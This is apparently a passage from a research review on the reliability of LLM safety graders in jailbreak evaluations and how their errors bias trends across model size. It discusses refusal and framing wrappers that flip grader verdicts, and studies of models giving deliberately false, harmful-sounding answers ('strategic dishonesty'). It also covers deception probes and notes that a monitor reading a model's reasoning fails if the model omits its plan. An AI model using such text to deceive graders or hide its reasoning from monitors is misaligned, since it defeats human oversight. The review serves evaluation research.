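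Wrappers that added a claim had larger effects on the same two graders. When a short refusal preceded the full harmful answer, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of 291 correct verdicts (19.9%) from unsafe to safe. The claim about a university course changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful answers. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of verdicts by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI safety grader, which is less than the grader's own inconsistency.

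These errors were mostly systematic. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini only reduced the 19.9% to 18.2%. In a human check of 100 changed verdicts, 90 were grader errors and the other ten came from wrong labels in the benchmark. But some wrappers made graders more accurate. For example, a closing moral warning led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers it had missed, and changed no verdicts from harmful to safe.

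Gao found much larger effects in the three small general-purpose models described earlier. For each of them, at least one of four kinds of harmless framing reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct verdicts on harmful answers, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench grader. Two of the small models had correctly flagged only 16 and 47 harmful answers, so their percentages are imprecise, but the gap between them and the HarmBench grader is too large to be due to chance.

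In Gao's test, introducing an unchanged answer as dialogue from a novel reversed only 1.5% of the HarmBench grader's correct verdicts. In another test, rewriting the answer itself as a story tripled the grader's misses. A grader can therefore resist added text and still be misled by a change in the answer's style. The rewriting test is probably more relevant to comparisons between models, because models differ in how they write the whole answer, not just in what they put around it.

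### Why the sizes of effect differ

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested graders that compare two answers instead of scoring one. They asked 11 general-purpose models which answer was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy (the share of choices for it minus the share for the original) was 97 percentage points.

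In a more realistic test, each pair contained answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. An apology can decide the verdict between otherwise identical answers, but it has less influence when the answers also differ in content.

Studies of attack success usually score each answer on its own, so a change of style matters only if it changes the grader's verdict between safe and unsafe. The table compares the effect of an opening apology or refusal under different conditions.

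| Grader | Task | Effect of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Compare an answer with its apologetic copy | Net preference of 76 points for the copy |
| GPT-4o-mini | Compare answers from two models | Win rate rises by 12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Score one answer, general instructions | 19.9% of correct harmful verdicts reversed |
| GPT-4o-mini | Score one answer, instructions to ignore tone and framing | 1.7% reversed |
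| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Score one answer, general instructions | 0.4% reversed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score one answer, short instructions | 83% reversed |
| HarmBench grader | Score one answer, its own instructions | 0.4% reversed |

The rows come from three studies that used different answers, openings and measures, so only the large differences mean much. The clearest comparison is between the two sets of instructions for scoring single answers with GPT-4o-mini, because the model and the answers were the same. The general instructions already stated that a refusal followed by usable detail counts as harmful, but shorter instructions to look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content worked far better.

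The direction of the effect also depends on the grader. Command R, a Cohere model, preferred the version without an apology by a net 49 points. In preliminary tests of four graders on four benchmarks, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found that none was reliable in every setting and that changes in formatting or phrasing could cause errors.

A grader can agree closely with people and still respond to style instead of content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader that responds only to apologies will agree with the human labels. It would do badly on a model that refuses without apologising, or one that apologises and then helps. In their tests, larger graders generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same developer, but were not consistently less sensitive to style.

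### Length

Verbosity bias is a grader's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured it in 21 graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The graders compared pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test of general quality with 2,391 human-judged comparisons. For every grader, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues contrast this with research from 2023, which they summarise as attributing 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to length.

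The two figures use different units. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to 0.01% of the variance, while 20% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The fall looks very large on either scale, but part of it may come from a change in the tests. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that earlier studies lengthened answers in ways that could also change their quality. In their own test, a model reworded answers at greater length without changing the meaning, and no grader's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. When two answers differed only in the longer wording, most graders with a clear preference favoured the shorter version.

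A correlation so close to zero is also surprising, because longer answers on a test of general quality often contain more of what the user wanted, so an unbiased grader might still prefer them somewhat. Without the same correlation for the human verdicts, a near-zero value could mean that graders ignore length or that they penalise it enough to offset the better content. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of grading instructions, and they do not claim that verbosity bias has disappeared.

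Neither study tested how length affects a grader that scores single answers for harm, which is the case that matters most for attack success rates. Eiras and colleagues came closer when they added a long harmless text to the end of each answer. The HarmBench grader then missed 24% of harmful answers, up from 12%, and 94% with the longest additions. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original answers, missed every harmful answer. ShieldGemma improved, missing 28% instead of 50%.

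These errors resemble the dilution that lowers toxicity scores. But the added text was an unrelated harmless answer, which a model would rarely write by itself. When a larger model writes more, it usually adds detail, warnings or alternatives on the same subject. The effect of these additions is probably between the small effect of longer wording and the large effect of unrelated text.

### An audit of real answers from four models

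Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested graders on answers that models gave under attack, rather than on style changes that researchers chose, as in the experiments so far. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B (B stands for billion parameters), both plainly and with four automated jailbreak methods.

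People rated the answers that the small trained StrongREJECT grader had scored as harmful. The ratings ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full help, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four other graders (HarmBench, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) scored the same answers.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. These two counts are probably right, because the paper also states that answers become rarer as the harm rating rises. If so, people rated as harmful only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged.

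A difference in definition is unlikely to explain this low figure. The human raters counted partial help and instructions that would fail in practice as harmful, so their definition was broader in these respects than StrongREJECT's, which focuses on specific and convincing help.

To compare the four other graders, Schwinn and colleagues used a subset of 2,746 answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% on this subset. The graders did little better on average, which is the source of the paper's title. (It gives the average accuracy on all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another.)

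Grading accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. The HarmBench grader was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 3 27B's. These answers were among the hardest to grade for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma. Correcting scores by attack alone, or by model alone, therefore could not remove the error.

Changing the cutoff did not help much either. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

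### Does the coin-flip result hold for ordinary grading?

The audit left out the answers that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, which include most of the plain refusals. The only harmless answers that remained were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly scored as unsafe, so the accuracy figures do not mean that graders are wrong about half of all answers.

An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. Grader A catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 harmless answers. Grader B also catches 90 and wrongly flags 45, and 36 of its false alarms are on the same answers as A's. B is right about 94.5% of all answers. But if researchers keep only the answers that A flagged, B catches 90% of the harmful ones and correctly passes 9 of the 45 harmless ones, or 20%. On a sample of these answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, B's accuracy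 would be 55%.

If B's errors had been unrelated to A's, B's accuracy on the balanced sample would have been 92.5%. The audit's low figures are therefore good evidence that graders share mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues also observed this directly. For some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a second grader's agreement only weakly confirms the first's verdict.

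The audit also cannot measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it scored as safe. The full set of labels does measure StrongREJECT's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Precision depends on both the grader and how rare harm is, so the 22% figure would not apply to a study with fewer attempts or more harmful answers.

### Repeated sampling collects false positives

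One of the jailbreak methods in the audit collects up to 10,000 answers to each request and keeps the one that a grader scores as most harmful. Even a very accurate grader will make mistakes among so many answers, and this method selects answers that the grader mistakenly scored as very harmful.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers to a request are harmful. A grader that catches 90% of harmful answers will flag 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.6% of the 9,980 harmless answers (a specificity of 99.4%), it adds about 60 false alarms. Only 18 of the roughly 78 flagged answers, or 23%, are then harmful. The audit's low precision is therefore consistent with graders' good results in ordinary tests.

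Grader errors accumulate when a study makes many attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if the grader flags any answer. With 10,000 independent attempts per request and no harmful answers, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make about 10% of requests look like successes, and a rate of one in 10,000 would raise that to 63%. A few hundred human labels could not detect such a difference in error rates between two model sizes.

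Schwinn and colleagues show that grader errors can change which attack appears most effective. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, the attack that relies on heavy sampling had the highest measured success rate. When they multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack's answers, the heavy-sampling attack had the lowest.

They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, five flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 71% of the time, and ten would 92% of the time. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other and can mislead a grader in the same way.

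### Which of these effects change with model size?

The audit found that graders were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers. This is the most direct evidence on size in these studies, but it is weak. The four models come from three developers, and only the two Gemma models belong to the same family. People also labelled answers selected using StrongREJECT, and this selection may have included harder cases from some models than from others. The lower accuracy could come from extra false alarms or extra misses, so it does not show the direction of the bias.

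Zhou and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the same style can cause more grading errors on one model's answers than on another's. For harmful answers with an added refusal, they reported GPT-4o-mini's errors separately for each model that had written the answers.

| Model that wrote the answer | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 of 72 (26%) |
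| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 74 (8%) |

If all four models had opened their harmful answers with this refusal, the grader would have made Vicuna-13B look much safer than GPT-4. The pattern doesn't show an effect of size, because the grader made more errors on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one, and these older models differ in much besides size. The subjects of the answers may also have mattered, since the errors were common on disinformation and absent on malware. The unevenness also depends on the grader, since Llama Guard 4's error rate with the university-course wrapper was 10–15% for each model.

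Style features such as garbled text, length and caveats could plausibly change with model size. But no study described here measured how such a feature changes across one model family and then showed that it changed a grader's error rates.

The error rates in *Know Thy Judge* illustrate what such a change could do. Suppose the smallest and largest models in a family both give harmful answers 20% of the time, but the smallest never writes in a narrative style, while the largest does so in half of its harmful answers and half of its harmless ones. As size increased, the harmful rate measured by the HarmBench grader would fall from 35% to 30%, while the rate measured by Llama Guard 3 would rise from 29% to 31%, even though the true rate stayed at 20%.

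## What happens when the graded model is more capable than its grader?

A grader that ignores style can still be wrong if it doesn't know the subject. Suppose a user asks how to get free time from a particular parking meter, and the model replies with a precise sequence of buttons. The answer helps only if the sequence works, and the text alone doesn't show whether it does. A grader that doesn't know how the meter works has to judge the answer by how plausible it seems, for example by whether the steps are specific and consistent with each other.

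A grader that is less capable than the model it grades can accept a wrong answer, especially if it would have given the same one, or reject a right answer that differs from its own. These errors can distort a comparison across model sizes because the grader is usually more capable than the smallest models but may be less capable than the largest.

### Shared mistakes in multiple-choice tests

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used saved answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

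When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because accurate models that all gave the right answer would then be marked as making the same mistake.

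The researchers then used the most accurate model from each provider as a grader, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched the grader's own. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

This flattens the trend in a hypothetical test of 100 questions. The grader answers 80 questions correctly and marks a small and a large model against its own answers.

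| Model's answer | Small model | Large model | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the grader is right | 45 | 78 | Correct |
| Right, but the grader is wrong | 5 | 10 | Wrong |
| Wrong, same as the grader's answer | 9 | 6 | Correct |
| Wrong, different from the grader's answer | 41 | 6 | Wrong |
| **True accuracy** | **50%** | **88%** | |
| **Measured accuracy** | **54%** | **84%** | |

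The true gain is 38 points, but the measured gain is 30. If the small model came from the grader's developer and shared 12 of the grader's wrong answers instead of 9, its measured accuracy would be 57% and the measured gain only 27 points. A perfect model would score 80%, while an exact copy of the grader would score 100%.

The grader also misses a larger share of the large model's mistakes. It accepts 9 of the small model's 50 wrong answers (18%) but 6 of the large model's 12 (50%). As models improve, their remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions, which the grader is also likely to get wrong. This is one way a fixed grader could catch a smaller share of failures as models get stronger, the problem Canale warned about.

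### From correct answers to harmful ones

Kim and colleagues studied whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Their result applies to safety only if the definition of harm depends on correctness. A grader needs little expertise to tell whether a model tried to answer a harmful request, but it may need a lot to tell whether the answer would work.

The grader must also rely on its own knowledge, and its mistakes on dangerous subjects must overlap with those of the models it grades. This overlap might differ from the overlap on exam questions, because developers often filter dangerous material out of training data. In the multiple-choice test, the grader's answers were fixed before the comparison. A grader that reads a model's answer might recognise a correct solution it could not have produced, which would reduce the penalty for strong models, but a confident wrong answer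 might also mislead it.

If these conditions hold, the direction of the bias depends on the kind of harm. When harm means useful help for an attacker, the grader makes weak models look too dangerous by accepting wrong instructions, and strong models look too safe by rejecting correct ones. Any real rise in danger with model size would then look smaller than it is.

In other cases the mistake itself is the harm, as with bad medical advice or code with a security hole. Suppose the grader in the invented test accepts the shared mistakes but never rejects a right answer. It would report harmful mistakes in 41% of the small model's answers, when the true rate is 50%. For the large model, which looks safest, it would report 6% when the true rate is 12%, missing half of the harmful mistakes.

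### Harmful-sounding answers with nothing true in them

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether graders notice that harmful information is false. They wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge, then kept the malicious tone while replacing more and more of the facts with false ones, until no true harmful information remained. Four models graded these answers using five sets of instructions from earlier jailbreak studies.

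| Grading model | Average share of false answers counted as jailbreaks | Range across instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 60–100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 0–100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 40–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 36–100% |

The larger Qwen model did no better on average than the smaller one, and GPT-4o did worst. The one 0% result may not be a success, because a grader that flags nothing would also score 0%. Some of the other verdicts may be correct under the instructions given, since a false answer with a malicious tone can still break a content policy. But they would be errors in a study of how much a model could help a criminal.

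Yan and colleagues also tested what the four models knew about drug production, weapons and financial fraud. In the basic setting, the models answered 62–65% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Qwen2.5-32B did better than the 7B version on multiple-choice questions (58% against 46%) but slightly worse on true-or-false (62% against 64%). A model that often fails to recognise false statements about a crime is unlikely to be reliable at grading answers that contain many of them.

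Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that jailbreak results were inflated because many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false, off-topic or incoherent. Their scoring system, BabyBLUE, runs further checks on answers that the HarmBench grader has flagged. For example, it runs requested code in an isolated environment and compares technical answers with notes from human experts.

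Human experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 of them (45%) harmful. The published counts give the following results for three scorers.

| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase list | 44% | 50% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench grader | 78% | 64% | 55.0% |
| BabyBLUE | 76% | 90% | 39.5% |

BabyBLUE wrongly flagged 11 harmless answers, while the HarmBench grader wrongly flagged 40. The phrase list's measured rate was closest to the true rate, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Its Youden's J was slightly below zero, so its individual classifications were no better than chance.

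Mei and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 2 chat model. Averaged over seven jailbreak methods and plain requests, the attack success rates for the 7B and 13B models were 38% and 37% with the phrase list, 23% and 19% with the HarmBench grader, and 9% for both with BabyBLUE. The choice of scorer changed the rates about fourfold but barely affected the difference between the two models. Because the models are close in size, this is weak evidence about what would happen over a wider range of sizes.

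BabyBLUE's expert notes let the grader rely less on its own knowledge. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly gives the grader a reference answer, much like the checklists that Huang and colleagues wrote for GuidedBench. This approach works only if someone knows the right answer. Without an expert note, BabyBLUE relies on a language model's knowledge again. A grader using a reference can also penalise a strong model for finding a correct method that the reference does not list.

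### Deliberately false answers

A model may give a false answer even when it could give a correct one. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately flawed so that they are harmless. They call this strategic dishonesty. These answers withhold the requested information, but a grader may count them as successful jailbreaks.

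According to Papernotes' summary of *Strategic Dishonesty*, the researchers in the main experiment told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once when answering a harmful request. Each model then had to choose between refusing, giving real help and giving false help. Grok-3 rarely chose false help, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did, although xAI developed all three.

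Across 41 models, the correlation between general capability and the tendency to choose false help was only 0.21, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The researchers also tested whether reasoning ability, the type of training or a general tendency to lie explained the choice, and found no clear cause. A study that compares a few sizes from one model family could therefore get a different trend depending on which models give false answers.

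More capable models did write more convincing false answers. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write harmful-sounding answers with deliberate errors, removed any refusals and gave the rest to eight graders. The graders counted false answers as successful attacks more often when they came from more capable models. Even StrongREJECT, which rates usefulness separately from refusal, failed to tell these answers from real help when it used GPT-5-mini as its grading model. Llama Guard seemed to do best only because it also misses much real harm.

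If a more capable model fools the grader more often, it could look more dangerous than a smaller model when it isn't. Suppose a small and a large model from the same family each refuse half of all harmful requests and give deliberately false answers to the other half, so neither gives an attacker anything useful. If the large model's false answers are more convincing, the grader might accept 90% of them as real, compared with 40% of the small model's. The measured attack success rate would then be 20% for the small model and 45% for the large one.

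These experiments show that graders have trouble detecting false answers, but they don't measure how often models give such answers in ordinary safety tests. The first experiment explicitly gave models the option of providing false help, and the second required it.

Panfilov and colleagues detected the false answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained the probes on pairs of honest and dishonest responses about the same facts. Papernotes reports that on three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the deliberately false answers and less than 5% of ordinary chat answers. The probes also worked on a model trained to give wrong answers to harmful-sounding maths problems without being told to, so they were not just detecting an instruction to lie.

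But probes can have uneven errors too. On maths problems with checkable answers, they worked well for large models and failed for small ones. They also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models. An earlier paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), reports that probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat, but concludes that this is not enough for a robust defence.

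Graders that read the models' written reasoning did about as well as the probes, because the reasoning often included the plan to give a false answer. This method would fail if a model left the plan out of its written reasoning.

### Does a stronger grader solve the problem?

More capable graders tend to make fewer errors, but the improvement is uneven. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight graders on general judgments of answer quality, not safety. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

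On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 62% for the 4B model and 68% for the 32B model. But on two of the other three datasets, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and both were improvements from 1.7B to 4B.

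The more accurate graders were also less biased on LLMBar. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts, but only 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. A measure of bias toward answers with harmless padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Even the newest MiniMax release, however, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

Researchers also try to reduce errors by taking a majority vote. Three graders that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would give a correct majority in

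0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of cases. The gain disappears if they make the same mistakes, because three copies of a wrong verdict are still wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a grader's errors correlate when it is asked several times, with some randomness in its output. The correlation (ρ) was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models on LLMBar. Raising the number of votes from one to five increased the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

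Their statistical model gives each question its own probability of a correct vote. The average probability is the grader's accuracy, and a higher ρ means that more questions have a probability close to 0 or 1. Repeated votes help little on such questions because nearly all the votes agree. In the example above, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the majority's accuracy from 90% to about 80.5%, hardly better than one grader. On LLMBar, the statistical model's predictions for repeated votes had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

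Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The high correlations above apply only to repeated votes from one grader, so a mixed panel may still help somewhat. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more mistakes, so a panel of the best graders may be less diverse than it looks, even if they come from different developers. This fits the jailbreak audit described earlier, in which graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

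The newest models may have no stronger grader, because the best one available may be the model under test or a closely related model. Using a related model again raises the problem that the grader and the tested model can make the same mistakes. Comparing answers with a reference answer, or running code to test whether it works, can help more than adding a grade from a similar model.

### Changing graders partway through a series

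Researchers may want to replace an old grader when the models they study become more capable. If they use the new grader only for the new models, they can no longer tell a change in the models from a change in the scoring. Yang and colleagues call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

Suppose every model in a family has a true harmful rate of 20%. The old grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so it flags 18% of responses correctly and 12% wrongly, for a measured rate of 30%. The new grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly flags only 4%, for a measured rate of 22%. If the old grader scores the small models and the more accurate new one scores the large models, harm appears to fall by 8 percentage points with size, even though the true rate is constant.

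Changing graders can also hide a real trend. If the true rate rose from 20% in the small models to 29% in the large ones, the measured rate would be 30% for the small models with the old grader and about 29.7% for the large ones with the new grader.

Rescoring every model's saved answers with the new grader removes this problem, as it did when Perspective API changed. Keeping the old grader for every model also avoids the switch, but that grader may miss more as the models become more capable.

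## Which published conclusions about size depend on the scorer?

Few published studies give enough detail to recalculate a size trend under a different scorer. One exception is the November 2026 comparison by Niloy and Rahaman, who scored the same answers from seven open models in two ways. In their data, the direction of the trend depends on which answers count as successful attacks.

### One set of answers, three trends

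Niloy and Rahaman's first scorer was a keyword refusal detector, which also treated any answer shorter than 50 characters as a refusal. Their second was a grader, Phi-4-14B, one of the seven models under test. It sorted the answers into four classes: harmful, partial (some harmful content, but with heavy caveats or missing detail), refusal and confused. They counted both harmful and partial answers as successes.

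The phrase list gave an attack success rate of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which made Meta's newer model look far less safe than the older one of the same size. The grader gave 17.2% and 18.4%. Most of the gap came from punctuation. The phrases on the list had straight apostrophes, but some models' refusals had curly ones, so the list missed them. At least 80 of the 472 answers that the list counted as successes were such refusals, 49 from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B. Counting those 49 as refusals would lower the rate for Llama-3.1-8B to 21.2%.

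The table lists the models by size. The last column also gives the number of harmful answers out of 250. The bottom row gives the rank correlation between size and success rate, calculated for this report from the published rates. A negative value means that larger models look safer.

| Model | Phrase list | Grader: harmful or partial | Grader: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% (3) |
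| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% (22) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% (3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% (1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% (5) |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% (7) |
| **Correlation with size** | **−0.63** | **−0.64** | **+0.32** |

Larger models look safer if partial answers count as successes, but slightly more dangerous if only fully harmful answers count. The choice matters because 464 of the 509 answers the grader counted as successes (91%) were partial.

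The phrase list and the grader give almost the same correlation (−0.63 and −0.64), but Llama-3.1-8B ranks as the most vulnerable model by the phrase list and the second safest by the grader. The similarity between the correlations is also partly luck. An apostrophe error caused the phrase list to misread 80 refusals, all from only two models. Removing them moves its correlation to −0.87, which would make it statistically significant even with seven models.

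None of these correlations is good evidence about size. Niloy and Rahaman report that theirs (−0.64) is not significant (p = 0.12). The positive one is based on 45 harmful answers, nearly half of them from Mistral-7B. Three more harmful answers from Llama-3.2-3B would bring it to about zero. Without Phi-4-14B, which graded its own answers, the two grader correlations become −0.71 and +0.16.

The grader's labels are also uncertain. Niloy and Rahaman have not validated them against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than the grader did. The grader saw only the first 500 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harmful details later on. After seeing the grader's results, the researchers also decided to count partial answers. The data show that the sign of a size trend can depend on the counting rule, but not that larger models are less safe.

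### A scorer that also trained the models

The main early evidence that safety training works better on larger models comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers did not know which model they were talking to.

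Each model size came in four types. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third generated 16 answers and kept the ones that a preference model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that the preference model rated highly. The preference model had learned from the workers' choices of the more harmful of two answers at each turn.

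Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of attacks in two ways. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and the preference model scored how harmless the answers were. The preference model's scores showed that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend was flat for the other three types. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

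The paper's main finding about RLHF therefore depends on scores from the preference model, which the RLHF models were trained to raise. Ganguli and colleagues note that these models are expected to score well by design. A larger model might be better at producing answers that the preference model scores highly, including some that people would not consider any safer. The preference model was also trained only on conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model, so it may score smaller models' answers less accurately.

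The models that used the preference model to pick the best of 16 answers were also the hardest to attack by the workers' ratings, which is some evidence that the preference model measures more than its own quirks. The workers' ratings could have missed a real trend because people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original worker was only 0.32 (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. All 1,000 conversations were with 52-billion-parameter models, so it is unknown whether people agree less about small models' answers.

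Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether the workers had the expertise to judge some answers, such as instructions for making drugs or weapons. If larger models gave more convincing instructions, the workers may have rated those attacks as more successful whether or not the instructions would work. Those higher ratings could offset a real improvement in refusals. The safest reading is that RLHF models improved with size on the measure they were trained for, but the human ratings don't show whether they improved more widely.

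### Studies that found no overall trend

When measured safety doesn't change with model size, size may have no effect, or scoring errors may have cancelled a real one. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and attack success within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same trained grader on 59 smaller chat models, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked the models 70 harmful questions, both directly and with 11 jailbreak methods. The correlation between size and average success rate was +0.11, which could easily be chance. *FalseReject* also found no consistent effect of size on the refusal of harmless requests, and the toxicity trends described earlier changed with the prompts.

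The average in the small-model study combines opposite trends. Larger models were more vulnerable to two automated jailbreaks, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, with significant correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. Both trends appear within the Qwen3 family, which includes a 14-billion-parameter model the researchers added for comparison.

| Qwen3 model | Direct request | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all 12 methods |
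|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models refuse plain requests more often but also follow a long, complicated jailbreak better. Smaller models often lose track of it and write something irrelevant. When a separate grader rated relevance, the model families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, which supports this explanation. Those answers are harmless, so scoring them as failed attacks is correct, but they show a lack of ability rather than better safety training.

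Scoring error could more easily explain the fall in the first column than the rise in the second. From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the direct success rate fell by only three questions out of 70. Small models produce more garbled answers, and in the GuidedBench tests the HarmBench grader counted 36% of such answers as successes. If a fifth of the smallest model's answers were garbled, that error alone would add about 7 points to its success rate. If the true rate for SimpleAdaptive were 96% at every size, the grader would have had to miss more than half of the smallest model's harmful answers. That is possible, but a real increase is more likely.

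The grader's definition of harm also tends to flatten the trend. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is poor, and some of the small models' successful answers only repeated a generic phrase such as "Use a sharp object". Wang and colleagues inspected answers manually, found such repetition common in the weaker families, and concluded that small models' harmful answers have limited practical use. Scoring usefulness would probably lower the smallest models' rates most, making the overall correlation with size more positive.

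The HarmBench result is less exposed to this problem, because chat models with 7 billion parameters seldom write broken text. But the developers checked their grader on a pooled set of answers, not separately at each size, so its errors could still hide a modest real trend.

Large differences are much harder for a scorer to create or hide than small ones. In the Llama comparison by Wan and colleagues, one attack was far more effective than another under all eight scoring methods, by 58 to 91 points depending on the method. But the choice of method changed which of the two models appeared safer, and they differed by less than a point in the human labels. Most published effects of model size are closer to that small gap between models than to the large gap between attacks.

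### Tasks that need no grader

A study can avoid graders by using tasks with known answers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by turning language models into classifiers. They replaced the part of each model that produces text with one that chooses between two labels, and trained the models on six tasks, such as recognising spam or checking whether two passwords match. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and their Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

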